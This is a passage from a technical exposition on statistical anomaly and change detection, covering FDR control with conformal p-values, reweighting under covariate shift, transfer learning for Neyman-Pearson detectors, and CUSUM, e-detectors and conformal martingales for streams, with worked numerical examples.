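The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, from 1995. Given m p-values and a target q, BH finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k observations with the lowest p-values. For example, with ten observations, a target of 10%, and five lowest p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.033, 0.035 and 0.2, the corresponding limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is above its limit, but the fourth is below its limit and all the higher ones are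 above theirs, so BH flags the four observations with the lowest p-values.

BH controls the FDR when the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new observation gets a higher p-value. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration observations, the correlation between the p-values of two normal observations is 1/(n + 2). This is tiny for one pair, but the effect can add up over a large batch. Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, fails for this reason. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a batch three times as large as the calibration set, its true error rate approaches 20.5% as both grow.

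BH is not affected in this way. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, a higher p-value for one normal observation makes high p-values for the others more likely. BH is valid under PRDS, so its FDR is at most π₀q, where π₀ is the share of normal observations in the batch. The proof requires the normal test observations to be independent of one another and of the calibration data. The bound again holds on average over calibration sets.

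Controlling the FDR in a large batch takes far more calibration data than controlling the false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. At a 10% target, BH would flag something among 100,050 observations only if at least 1,001 of them had that p-value. On a typical day, only about 100 normal observations and at most 50 anomalies would have it, so BH would flag nothing. Even if all 50 anomalies scored above every calibration point, the team would need roughly 18,000 calibration scores before BH could usually flag them.

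### A shift of known size

Now suppose that normal data change from a distribution P to a distribution P′ after calibration, and that the total variation distance between them is ρ. For a fixed calibration set, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most ρ, as with any fixed threshold. Averaging over calibration sets gives

false-alarm rate after the shift ≤ α + ρ.

If α is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, the bound is 11%. A team that planned for 1,000 false alarms a day could get up to 11,000. The true rate can come close to the bound. If 10% of normal traffic moves to a new type of device whose scores all lie above the threshold, and the rest stays the same, the false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

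To keep the bound at 2%, the team would have to know that ρ is at most 0.01. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, that means the mean can change by only 0.025. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that an additive bound can mean a substantial increase in errors when the target is very low.

A limit on the ratio between the two distributions is more useful for small α. If no event is more than B times as likely under P′ as under P, the false-alarm rate after the shift is at most Bα. With B = 2 and α = 1%, it is at most 2%, whatever the total variation distance. But no finite B exists when the mean of a Gaussian shifts even slightly, because the density ratio grows without limit in one tail.

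### Giving recent data more weight

Under gradual drift, recent calibration data resemble the next observation more closely than old data do. Barber and colleagues let the user give each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Their method produces prediction intervals, but it translates directly into a weighted p-value:

p = (1 + total weight of calibration scores at or above s) / (1 + total weight of all calibration scores)

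For independent observations and a scoring model fitted on separate data, their theorem implies

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 · Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the i-th calibration score and that of a new normal score. Because only the scores matter, a shift in features that the scoring model ignores has no effect on the bound.

The proof extends the ranking argument. We give the new observation weight 1 and divide all weights by their total. We call a score "strange" if it lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores, so strange scores together hold at most a share α of the weight. We then pick a position at random, with probability equal to its weight, and swap the observation there with the new one. If the new observation caused a false alarm, the chosen position holds a strange score after the swap. This would happen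 with probability at most α if the swap left the joint distribution unchanged. The extra term is the weighted average effect of the swap, and the factor of 2 arises because a swap changes two positions.

If the data are exchangeable, the extra term is zero and the original guarantee holds for any fixed weights. For one abrupt shift after calibration, however, all the dᵢ equal ρ, and the bound approaches α + 2ρ as the calibration set grows. The direct argument gives the tighter bound α + ρ.

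A common choice is to multiply the weight by a factor γ below 1 for each step into the past. Barber and colleagues show that if dᵢ grows by at most ε per step, drift adds at most 2ε/(1 − γ) to the false-alarm rate. If the distribution changed abruptly k observations ago and was stable both before and after, the change adds at most γᵏ. The table uses a long calibration history, α = 1% and ε = 0.00001. The last column assumes an abrupt change without drift.

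| γ | Smallest p-value | False-alarm bound under drift | Observations after an abrupt change until the bound is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.2% | 459 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 919 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 4,603 |

Forgetting faster improves both bounds but makes the p-values coarser. With this weighting, the smallest p-value is about 1 − γ, so a detector that flags at α needs 1 − γ ≤ α. The drift term is then at least 2ε/α. To keep the bound at 2% with α = 1%, ε must be at most 0.00005 per observation, or 0.05 over 1,000 observations. The team can rarely verify such a rate from data, and tests that monitor a stream for exchangeability can only give evidence that it has failed.

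Barber and colleagues tested the method on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used prediction intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time, which corresponds to a 10% false-alarm rate. Unweighted intervals missed 14.8% of values, and weighting with γ = 0.99 cut this to 11.0%. When they shuffled the same data randomly to make them exchangeable, the unweighted intervals missed 10.1%.

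Weighting helped more, but left a larger gap to the target, in predictions of how the US presidential vote changed from 2016 to 2020. The calibration counties were in the Eastern time zone and the test counties were elsewhere. Calibration counties with similar demographics got more weight. With ordinary regression, the intervals missed 25.7% of counties without weights and 18.0% with them, against a target of 10%. The remaining gap is consistent with the theorem, because similar demographics did not make the counties exchangeable.

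### Correcting for a known shift

If the team knows how the normal distribution has changed, it can remove the extra term altogether. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration point by the likelihood ratio w(x) = P′(x)/P(x), which measures how much more common x has become. Their setting is covariate shift, in which the distribution of some features changes but the distribution of everything else, given those features, stays the same. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the corresponding p-value for outlier detection. With higher scores meaning more anomalous, it is

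p = (w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1[sᵢ ≥ s]) / (w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ))

where 1[sᵢ ≥ s] is 1 if the calibration score is at or above s and 0 otherwise.

To see why this works, suppose we have all n + 1 observations but don't know which is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the probability is proportional to w, because values that have become more common are more likely to have come from P′. The observations that would have p ≤ α if they were the new one together have at most a fraction α of the total weight, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. The team needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. But every kind of normal observation that can occur after the shift must also have been possible before it, since weighting can't make up for data the team could never have collected.

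*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 text, illustrates the correction with two groups whose frequencies change. A bank could face the same situation if 900 of its 1,000 normal calibration payments are domestic and 100 are foreign, in line with past traffic, but half of new normal payments are foreign. At the original threshold, 0.5% of normal domestic payments and 5.5% of normal foreign ones raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises from 1% under the old mix to 3% under the new one. The total variation distance between the mixes is 0.4, so the α + ρ bound on the false-alarm rate is 41%.

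The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for domestic payments and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for foreign ones. Weighting by these ratios restores the guarantee of 1%, but the result now relies heavily on 100 foreign payments. Tibshirani and colleagues measure the loss with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ w(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)²

For the bank this is 1,000²/2,778, or 360, so the false-alarm rate will vary between calibration sets roughly as much as it would with 360 unweighted payments.

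Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known probabilities and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

| Method under the shift | Average coverage | Error rate (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| True weights | 90.8% | 9.2% |
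| Estimated weights | 91.0% | 9.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits with the true weights than for unweighted intervals without a shift. The reduced effective sample size fully explained the difference. The weights were estimated by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted test inputs and using its odds, p̂/(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the estimated probability that an input comes from the test set. The data had only five input features, and estimating the weights is much harder in high dimensions.

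Errors in the estimated weights loosen the guarantee. If every estimated weight is within a factor g of the true one, the false-alarm rate is at most g²α/(1 + (g² − 1)α). With α = 1%, this bound is 2.2% for g = 1.5 and 8.3% for g = 3. Barber and colleagues point out that even when there is no shift, likelihood-ratio weighting with poorly estimated weights has no guarantee, whereas their fixed weights keep the exact guarantee.

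The ratio is easiest to know when the team caused the shift. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a reference panel of normal transactions that includes extra female users to balance the sexes, where the sampling rates determine the weights. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes a similar case in detecting adversarial prompts to language models, where the reference prompts differ from ordinary prompts because they were chosen by features of their writers.

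The way a team trains its scoring model can also break exchangeability. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) considers searches for new particles in which a classifier learns to separate events in the region under study from events in neighbouring regions. The classifier's scores can differ between the regions even without a new particle. The paper treats this difference as a covariate shift and corrects for it with weighted p-values.

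### False discoveries after reweighting

Weighting makes each p-value valid again but can break the positive dependence (PRDS) that BH relies on. With equal weights, an unusually low p-value for a normal observation suggests that the calibration scores are low, which lowers the other p-values too. With unequal weights, a low p-value may instead reflect an unusual mix of weights in the calibration set, which can raise other p-values. Jin and Candès construct a case in which the weighted p-values are not PRDS.

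Their alternative, weighted conformalized selection (WCS), computes a separate threshold for each observation. To test observation j, it recalculates the other p-values as if j belonged to the calibration set, sets j's p-value to zero and runs BH. The number of observations flagged in this run determines j's threshold. Observations whose original p-values are at or below their thresholds become candidates, and a final pruning step removes some of them. Given the unordered set containing the calibration data and a normal observation j, the p-value of j is independent of the recalculated ones. This conditional independence makes it possible to prove that the FDR is at most π₀q when the weights are known.

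In simulations with 1,000 calibration points, 1,000 test points and an OCSVM score, WCS and plain BH both kept the FDR below the 10% target and found almost the same share of outliers. On records of a bank's marketing calls, the two methods disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test cases. Jin and Candès therefore considered BH a reasonable practical option, although they could not prove that it controls the FDR in finite samples.

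Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that it does not always do so. One constructed example, with 80 calibration points and eight test points, has an FDR of 11.4% against a target of 10%. This example comes from the related task of selecting candidates with high outcomes, and its largest weight is 137 times its smallest. The known violations are smaller when all the test points are normal, and Lim's certified example for that case has an FDR of 80.02% against a target of 80%.

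Lim also proves an upper limit on the excess that depends on the number of calibration points n, the number of test points m, the target q and the ratio B between the largest and smallest weights. When Bm/(nq) is small, the relative excess is at most of order √(Bm/(nq)). In the bank example, B is 9. With 10,000 calibration payments, ten new payments and a target of 10%, the full formula limits the FDR to about 20%. Lim also searched a simplified large-sample model for worst cases, and the results suggest an FDR nearer 10.5%, but this is not a proved limit. A team that needs a proven guarantee can use WCS or run BH at a lower target, which Lim derives from n, m, q and B.

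Another approach uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 for a normal observation, so a large one is evidence of an anomaly. FDR control with e-values does not require positive dependence, and *Full-conformal novelty detection* extends its e-value method to known shifts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents the software package nonconform, compares equal, estimated and true weights in an example with a 10% FDR target. In that example, weighting brought the measured FDR back under control.

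### Anomalies that reweighting hides

Because all these guarantees concern normal observations, a correction can satisfy them while making anomalies impossible to detect. Suppose only 10 of the bank's 1,000 calibration payments are foreign, matching a past share of 1%, and the share then rises to 50%. The correction gives each foreign payment a weight of 50 and each domestic payment a weight of about 0.5. A new payment's own weight counts toward its p-value, so a foreign payment's p-value is at least 50/1,050, or 4.8%. At α = 1%, the detector flags no foreign payments, however high their scores, and so misses all foreign fraud.

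The effective sample size here is about 40, which would suggest a smallest possible p-value of about 2.4% for every payment. The actual minimum is twice that for foreign payments and only 0.05% for domestic ones. *Beyond Validity* (2026), which studies the limits of detection power, cautions that the effective sample size does not exactly replace n in finite-sample guarantees. A team can check for this blind spot before deployment by computing the smallest possible p-value for each group.

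Estimated weights can make a detector miss anomalies even when normal data have not changed. Recent unlabelled data may already contain attacks, and a classifier trained to separate recent data from calibration data will learn to recognize them. Suppose the team has 1,000 calibration observations and 1,000 recent ones, of which 50 are attacks of a distinctive new type. An accurate classifier gives normal observations odds of about 0.95 of being recent. It gives attacks the highest odds it can, which are 99 if the team caps its probabilities at 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for one of their classifiers. With these odds as weights, an attack's p-value is at least 99/(950 + 99), or 9.4%, so the detector misses all 50 at α = 1%. The team can reduce this risk by estimating weights only from features that attacks do not affect, if the shift is confined to those features.

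Even with correct weights, the number of anomalies found depends on the score. In the marketing data, Jin and Candès treated successful calls as the outliers. All their methods controlled the FDR, but they found far fewer successes with a score trained only on unsuccessful calls than with one trained on both kinds of call.

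## Carrying a detector over to a new distribution with data from both

Conformal guarantees bound only false alarms, because they use no information about anomalies. A team with labelled anomalies can also bound the miss rate. Often most of those anomalies come from an old setting (the source), while the detector must work in a new one (the target). For example, a network operator may have recorded thousands of attacks on one type of device and only a handful on its successor.

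Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, state the problem formally for the case where normal data stay the same and only the anomalies change. Let H be the class of detection rules that the team considers. For a rule h, let A(h) be its false-alarm rate, and let M_S(h) and M_T(h) be its miss rates on source and target anomalies. The team wants to

minimize M_T(h) over h in H, subject to A(h) ≤ α

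but has to work from independent samples of n₀ normal observations, n_S source anomalies and n_T target anomalies, where n_T may be zero. The guarantee allows a false-alarm rate of α + ε₀, where the slack ε₀ shrinks roughly like 1/√n₀. It also bounds the excess miss rate, M_T(ĥ) − M_T(h*_T), where ĥ is the rule the team ends up with and h*_T is the best rule in H within the cap. A small excess does not mean few misses. In the Gaussian example with means 0 and 3, a detector with no excess still misses 25% of anomalies at 1% false alarms.

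### What old anomalies reveal about new ones

Source and target anomalies can differ a lot and still have the same best detector. Suppose normal scores centre on 0, source anomalies on 5 and target anomalies on 3, all with standard deviation 1. With false alarms capped at 1%, the best rule for both kinds of anomaly is to flag scores above 2.326. A classifier that minimized total errors on balanced data would need a threshold of 2.5 for the source and 1.5 for the target. The source anomalies are useful here because they show that anomalies tend to score higher than normal data, which is also true in the target.

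If target anomalies centre on −3 instead, the best source rule flags scores in the wrong direction and misses nearly all of them. The best target rule, which flags scores below −2.326, misses 25%. The difference between their miss rates on the target, about 75 percentage points, is Δ, and more source data cannot reduce it.

Even when Δ is zero, source anomalies may reveal the best rule slowly, because few of them lie near its boundary. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent ρ, which they adapt from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), a work on ordinary classification. Let h*_S be the best source rule. The exponent is ρ if, for some constant C,

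M_T(h) − M_T(h*_S) ≤ [C · (M_S(h) − M_S(h*_S))]^(1/ρ)

for every rule h in H whose false-alarm rate is at most α plus a small margin, counting negative differences as zero. In one of their examples, target anomalies are uniform between 0 and 1, source anomalies have density ρx^(ρ−1) on the same interval, and each rule flags everything from some cutoff t up to 1. The best cutoff is 0 for both. A rule with t = 0.1 misses 10% of target anomalies, but only 1% of source anomalies if ρ is 2 and 0.01% if ρ is 4. A source sample therefore gives little warning that the cutoff is too high.

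Transfer is also asymmetric. In this example with ρ = 2, swapping the source and target distributions lowers the exponent to ½, and a rule that misses 10% of source anomalies then misses only 1% of target anomalies. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) makes the same point about ordinary classification, where an exponent below 1 means that source data can be more useful than target data.

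### The rate, with numbers

Kalan and Kpotufe prove a lower bound on the excess miss rate that applies to every method. Let d be the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its rules can split into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. If d is at least 3 and α is below ½, then for any method there is a problem with the given Δ and ρ on which its expected excess miss rate is at least a constant times

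min{ Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2) }

They also give a procedure that matches this rate up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first and second terms are the errors from learning on the source alone and the target alone, respectively. In the worst case, combining the samples therefore improves on the better of these two errors by at most a constant factor.

The next table omits constants and logarithms and sets Δ = 0, d = 10 and n_S = 100,000. The last column gives the number of target anomalies at which the second term equals the first.

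| Transfer exponent ρ | Source term | Equivalent number of target anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 32% | 100 |

With ρ = 4, a team would gain as much from 100 new anomalies as from its archive of 100,000. If Δ is 5%, the source term is still 5% even with an unlimited archive, and target data give a better rate once the team has more than 4,000 anomalies from the target. In practice the team knows neither Δ nor ρ, so it cannot use the formula to decide which sample to trust.

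The slack on false alarms is a weaker part of the result. With d = 10 and 95% confidence in the false-alarm bound, the formula for ε₀ gives a slack of 39 percentage points for 100,000 normal observations. Reducing it to one point would take about 250 million normal observations. The formula requires so many because it covers every rule in H at once. A team can test its finished rule separately on fresh normal observations. If 100 out of 10,000 raised alarms, the false-alarm rate would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

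### Protection against a misleading source

The procedure of Kalan and Kpotufe uses the target anomalies as a check. It first finds the rule with the fewest misses on the source sample, ĥ_S, and the rule with the fewest on the target sample, ĥ_T, both within the false-alarm cap plus half the slack. It then compares their miss rates on the target sample and keeps ĥ_S unless it does worse than ĥ_T by more than a tolerance. The tolerance is a constant times √A, where

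A = (d/n_T) · log(n_T/d) + (1/n_T) · log(1/δ)

when n_T is at least d, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The proof covers the case where sampling errors stay within the tolerance. ĥ_S then passes the check whenever it is truly at least as good as ĥ_T. If it fails, ĥ_T is better, so the chosen rule does at least as well as ĥ_S either way. If it passes, it is at most about two tolerances worse than ĥ_T. The chosen rule therefore achieves both the source rate and the target rate, and the team doesn't need to know beforehand how the two settings are related.

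How much protection this gives depends on n_T. With d = 10, n_T = 100 and a constant of 1, the tolerance is about 48 percentage points even without the δ term, so a source rule whose miss rate on target anomalies is 40 points higher than that of ĥ_T would pass the check. The check cannot be run without target anomalies.

In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) turn the idea into a practical algorithm. Minimizing error counts directly is computationally intractable, so they use a surrogate loss, a continuous penalty that grows as a rule becomes more confidently wrong. Their method minimizes the loss on source anomalies while capping the loss on normal data and requiring the loss on target anomalies to be close to the lowest achievable. The surrogate loss is never below the error count, so the cap also limits the true false-alarm rate.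 The bound on excess misses applies to the surrogate loss but not directly to the miss rate. It has the same form as before, with a source term of order n_S^(−1/(2ρ)) plus a multiple of Δ, and a target term of order n_T^(−1/2). The paper proves no matching lower bound for the surrogate loss.

In experiments, the algorithm trained networks with different weights on the source data. It kept those whose miss rate on the target sample was within 0.5/√n_T of the best (about 7 percentage points with 50 target anomalies), then chose the one that missed the fewest source anomalies. The table shows miss rates on target test data, averaged over ten runs, with 2,500 source anomalies and 4,000 normal observations from the target. The intended false-alarm rate was 10% for the loan data and 5% elsewhere.

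| Task | Both samples | Target only | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, nearby source region | 26% | 29% | 40% |
| Heavy rain, two neighbouring source regions | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Heavy rain, source on another continent | 37% | 40% | 70% |
| Loan defaults, older borrowers as source | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| Synthetic data, source identical to target | 45% | 60% | 42% |

In the first and third rows, the algorithm avoided the large losses caused by using source data alone, but its advantage over using target data alone was within the reported variation between runs. The clearest gain was on loan defaults, where using both samples did much better than using either alone. When the source was identical to the target, the algorithm's caution worsened its result by about three points.

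### When normal data change as well

If normal data also shift, a rule that meets the false-alarm cap on the source may exceed it on the target. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, measure this effect with a transfer modulus, φ₀(ε), the highest target false-alarm rate of any rule in H whose source rate is at most ε. For threshold rules on Gaussian scores whose normal mean has risen by 0.5, φ₀(1%) is 3.4%, and guaranteeing 1% on the target would require a source cap of 0.24%. A second modulus, φ₁, is the equivalent measure for excess misses.

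The team does not know φ₀, so the procedure chooses a source cap from data. It starts with the rules that meet the false-alarm cap on the target sample, within sampling error, and have close to the fewest misses there. It then lowers the permitted source false-alarm rate to α̂, the lowest level, no smaller than α, that at least one of these rules still meets. From the rules that meet α̂, it picks one that does nearly as well as possible on both source and target anomalies or, if there is none, the one with the fewest target misses.

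Like the 2025 algorithm, this method has guarantees for a surrogate loss. With high probability,

false-alarm loss ≤ min{ α + 2ε₀,T, φ₀(α̂ + 2ε₀,S) }

excess miss loss ≤ c · min{ ε₁,T, Δ′ + φ₁(4ε₁,S) }

where c is a constant and each ε shrinks like 1/√n for its own sample: normal (0) or anomalous (1), source (S) or target (T). Δ′ is the extra target loss of the rule that is best for source anomalies among those that meet the cap in both settings. In both bounds the first term comes from target data alone, so an unhelpful source does no harm beyond constant factors. These are upper bounds, without a matching lower bound.

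Source data reduce false alarms only when the shift is in the right direction. Suppose a team uses threshold rules with α = 1%, and source normal scores are centred on 0. If target normal scores are centred on −0.5, the best target threshold is 1.826, which flags 3.4% of source normal data. A large source sample gives a precise estimate of that rate, so it can rule out lower thresholds that a small target sample cannot. If target normal scores are centred on +0.5, the best threshold is 2.826, which flags only 0.24% of source normal data. The procedure never sets the source cap below 1%, so the source data rule out none of the thresholds near 2.826.

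The theorem also needs a large target sample of normal data. It assumes a convex loss and a convex class H, at least as many normal observations as anomalies from the target, and ε₀,T ≤ 7α/16. At 95% confidence, the last condition requires more than 80,000 normal target observations for α = 10%, and 100 times as many for α = 1%, even before accounting for the complexity of H. The paper's experiments on heavy rain used only 40 normal and 40 anomalous target observations, so they test the method far outside the theorem's conditions. In those experiments, with α = 10%, adding a helpful source kept false alarms closer to the cap than using target data alone, and it reduced misses. With an unhelpful source, the method did about as well as with target data alone.

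### Why the form of the shift matters

A shift can leave both error rates unchanged and still make alarms much less useful. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, points out that the Neyman-Pearson problem does not involve the share of anomalies, so its best rule stays the same if only that share changes (label shift). A detector with 1% false alarms and 25% misses keeps those rates when anomalies fall from 10% to 1% of traffic, but the share of its alarms that are genuine falls from 89% to 43%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends this result to detectors that can abstain, with limits on both error rates that hold for any mix of the two classes.

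Scott also considers a broader shift, in which the distribution of inputs and the probability that a given input is anomalous may both change, but the ranking of inputs from least to most likely to be anomalous stays the same. A team can then keep its old ranking and use unlabelled target data to set a threshold that flags, say, 1% of all traffic. With enough data, the detection rate approaches the highest possible for that number of alarms, provided that every kind of target input could also occur in the source. The method caps the number of alarms rather than the false-alarm rate, and it fails if the ranking changes.

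*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of shift in selective prediction, where a system acts on a model's output only when a confidence score is high enough. Precision is the share of acted-on outputs that are correct, and coverage is the share of traffic on which the system acts. The experiments used CLINC150, a dataset of user requests sorted by intent, with some out-of-scope requests that fit none of the intents. A certification step chose confidence thresholds intended to guarantee 90% precision. The shift experiment had 11 scenarios and five trained models, with 30 repetitions for each model. Some scenarios changed only the share of out-of-scope requests. Others left the inputs unchanged and turned a fraction of the correct, high-confidence outputs into errors.

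When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of traffic, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Priye and colleagues tried two ways of reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix.

| Policy at 30% out-of-scope traffic | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reweighting, with the new mix known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting estimated by a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Only exact reweighting restored the target precision, but the system then acted on less than half of the traffic. Exact reweighting also discards calibration examples until out-of-scope requests make up the required share. If that share is 30%, a pool with 6.25% out-of-scope requests, as in the study's evaluation data, can keep at most 21% of its examples.

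When only the outcomes changed, reweighting had no effect because the likelihood ratios of the inputs all equal 1. A similar shift occurs in fraud detection if criminals take over a familiar merchant account and its payments look the same as before. When 5% of the high-confidence outputs were turned into errors, recalibration on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no threshold could be certified in any repetition, so the system abstained on everything.

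Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. It detected a 2.5% change in outcomes within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one labelled request, the system would have handled 40,000 requests over those 2,000 probes.

### Labels and dates from the new setting

The transfer guarantees assume that the labelled target anomalies are a random sample, but in deployment, observations often get labelled only when somebody investigates an alarm. If some new anomalies score high and others low, only the high-scoring ones get labelled, so the old detector appears to miss none and the check against a misleading source passes. To avoid this bias, a team has to label randomly chosen observations. With 50 anomalies among 100,050 observations a day, as in the earlier example, it would have to label about 100,000 observations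 to find 50 anomalies.

Suk and Kpotufe point out that the transfer results also assume the team knows which data are source and which are target. In a stream, the team may not know when the distribution changed. If it dates the change too early, it mixes old anomalies into the target sample, which can make the old detector look better than it is. If it dates the change too late, it counts some of its scarce target data as source data.

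## Streams whose distribution changes at unknown times

A team that monitors a stream usually has to infer from the data when the distribution has changed. Most guarantees for this problem assume that change points divide the stream into phases and that the data within each phase are i.i.d.

### How fast a detector can find a change

Suppose observations follow a distribution P until an unknown time and a distribution Q afterwards. A change detector raises an alarm when it finds enough evidence of a change. Its average time to a false alarm, also called the average run length, is the expected number of observations before an alarm if the distribution never changes. A good detector has a long average time to a false alarm and a short detection delay.

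In 1954 E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure for the case where both densities, p and q, are known. It starts with W₀ = 0 and updates

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log(q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)))

until Wₜ reaches log γ, where γ is the average time to a false alarm that the team wants. Before the change, the log-ratio is negative on average, so the sum stays near zero. The floor at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a deficit. After the change, the sum rises by D(Q‖P) per observation on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It therefore reaches the threshold after about log γ / D(Q‖P) observations. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this is the best possible rate. As γ grows, no detector with an average time to a false alarm of at least γ can have a smaller leading term in its worst-case delay.

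Suppose the readings are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises from 0 to m. Each reading x then adds mx − m²/2 to the sum, and the divergence is m²/2. The table gives the leading term of the delay for a stream of 100,000 observations a day.

| Rise in the mean | Divergence | Delay at one false alarm a day | Delay at one false alarm in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 23 | 32 |
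| 0.5 | 0.125 | 92 | 129 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,303 | 3,224 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only 40%. Small shifts are also much easier to detect in a stream than in a single observation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector misses 98.7% of individual anomalies whose mean differs by 0.1, but CUSUM detects a lasting shift of that size within a few thousand observations.

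The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. Let Lᵢ = q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ), and let Rₜ be the sum, over every starting time k up to t, of the product Lₖ · … · Lₜ. Each ratio averages 1 under P, so if no change occurs, the expected value of Rₜ grows by 1 per observation. The expected value of R at the time of the alarm therefore equals the expected number of observations so far. A detector that waits until R reaches γ thus runs for at least γ observations on average. CUSUM uses the largest of the products instead of their sum, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier, and the same bound holds.

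A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm immediately with probability 90%, and otherwise after 100 million observations, has an average time to a false alarm of 10 million observations. CUSUM cannot behave this way, because the proof also shows that its probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With γ = 10 million, the probability of a false alarm on the first day is at most 1%.

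A stricter requirement caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that a detector cannot meet this cap and also have a finite average time to a false alarm, because a finite average means it will certainly raise one eventually. Under the cap, the leading term of the delay becomes log T / D(Q‖P), where T is the time of the change, so later changes take longer to detect.

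CUSUM also depends on the right densities. Suppose it is designed for a rise in the mean from 0 to 1, with γ = 10 million. If the mean rises by only 0.2, the sum still tends to fall after the change, and the average delay is nearly 180,000 observations. A CUSUM designed for that smaller rise would need about 800. If the normal mean is really 0.1 instead of 0, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm drops to about 400,000 observations. A single corrupted reading above 16.7 sets off the alarm, so streams with corrupted data need other methods.

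### Detecting a change between unknown distributions

The proof for CUSUM uses only one property of R, which is that its expected value grows by at most 1 per observation while nothing has changed. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo turn this property into a definition. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution in a chosen class of normal distributions. Raising an alarm when M reaches γ then guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least γ for the whole class.

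For example, suppose we know only that normal scores lie between 0 and 1 and have mean 0.1. The factor 1 + 2(x − 0.1), where x is the score, averages 1 for every such distribution, so it can replace the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.6 doubles the evidence for a change, and a score of 0 reduces it by 20%. For many problems of this kind, e-detectors were the first methods with a proven average time to a false alarm, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

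The normal mean need not be known either. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, compute the evidence against every possible constant mean and raise an alarm only when all of them are implausible. For data with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the leading term of the delay is log γ divided by (μ − ν)²/(2σ²), where μ and ν are the means before and after the change. This matches the Gaussian figures in the table, even though the detector is given neither mean. The change must come late enough for the detector to learn the old mean, because a stream that changes at the very start looks the same as one that never changes.

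Conformal martingales avoid assumptions about tails or means by using only ranks. Each new observation gets a conformal p-value based on its rank among the observations so far. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The method starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by f(p) for each p-value, where f is a non-negative function with average 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

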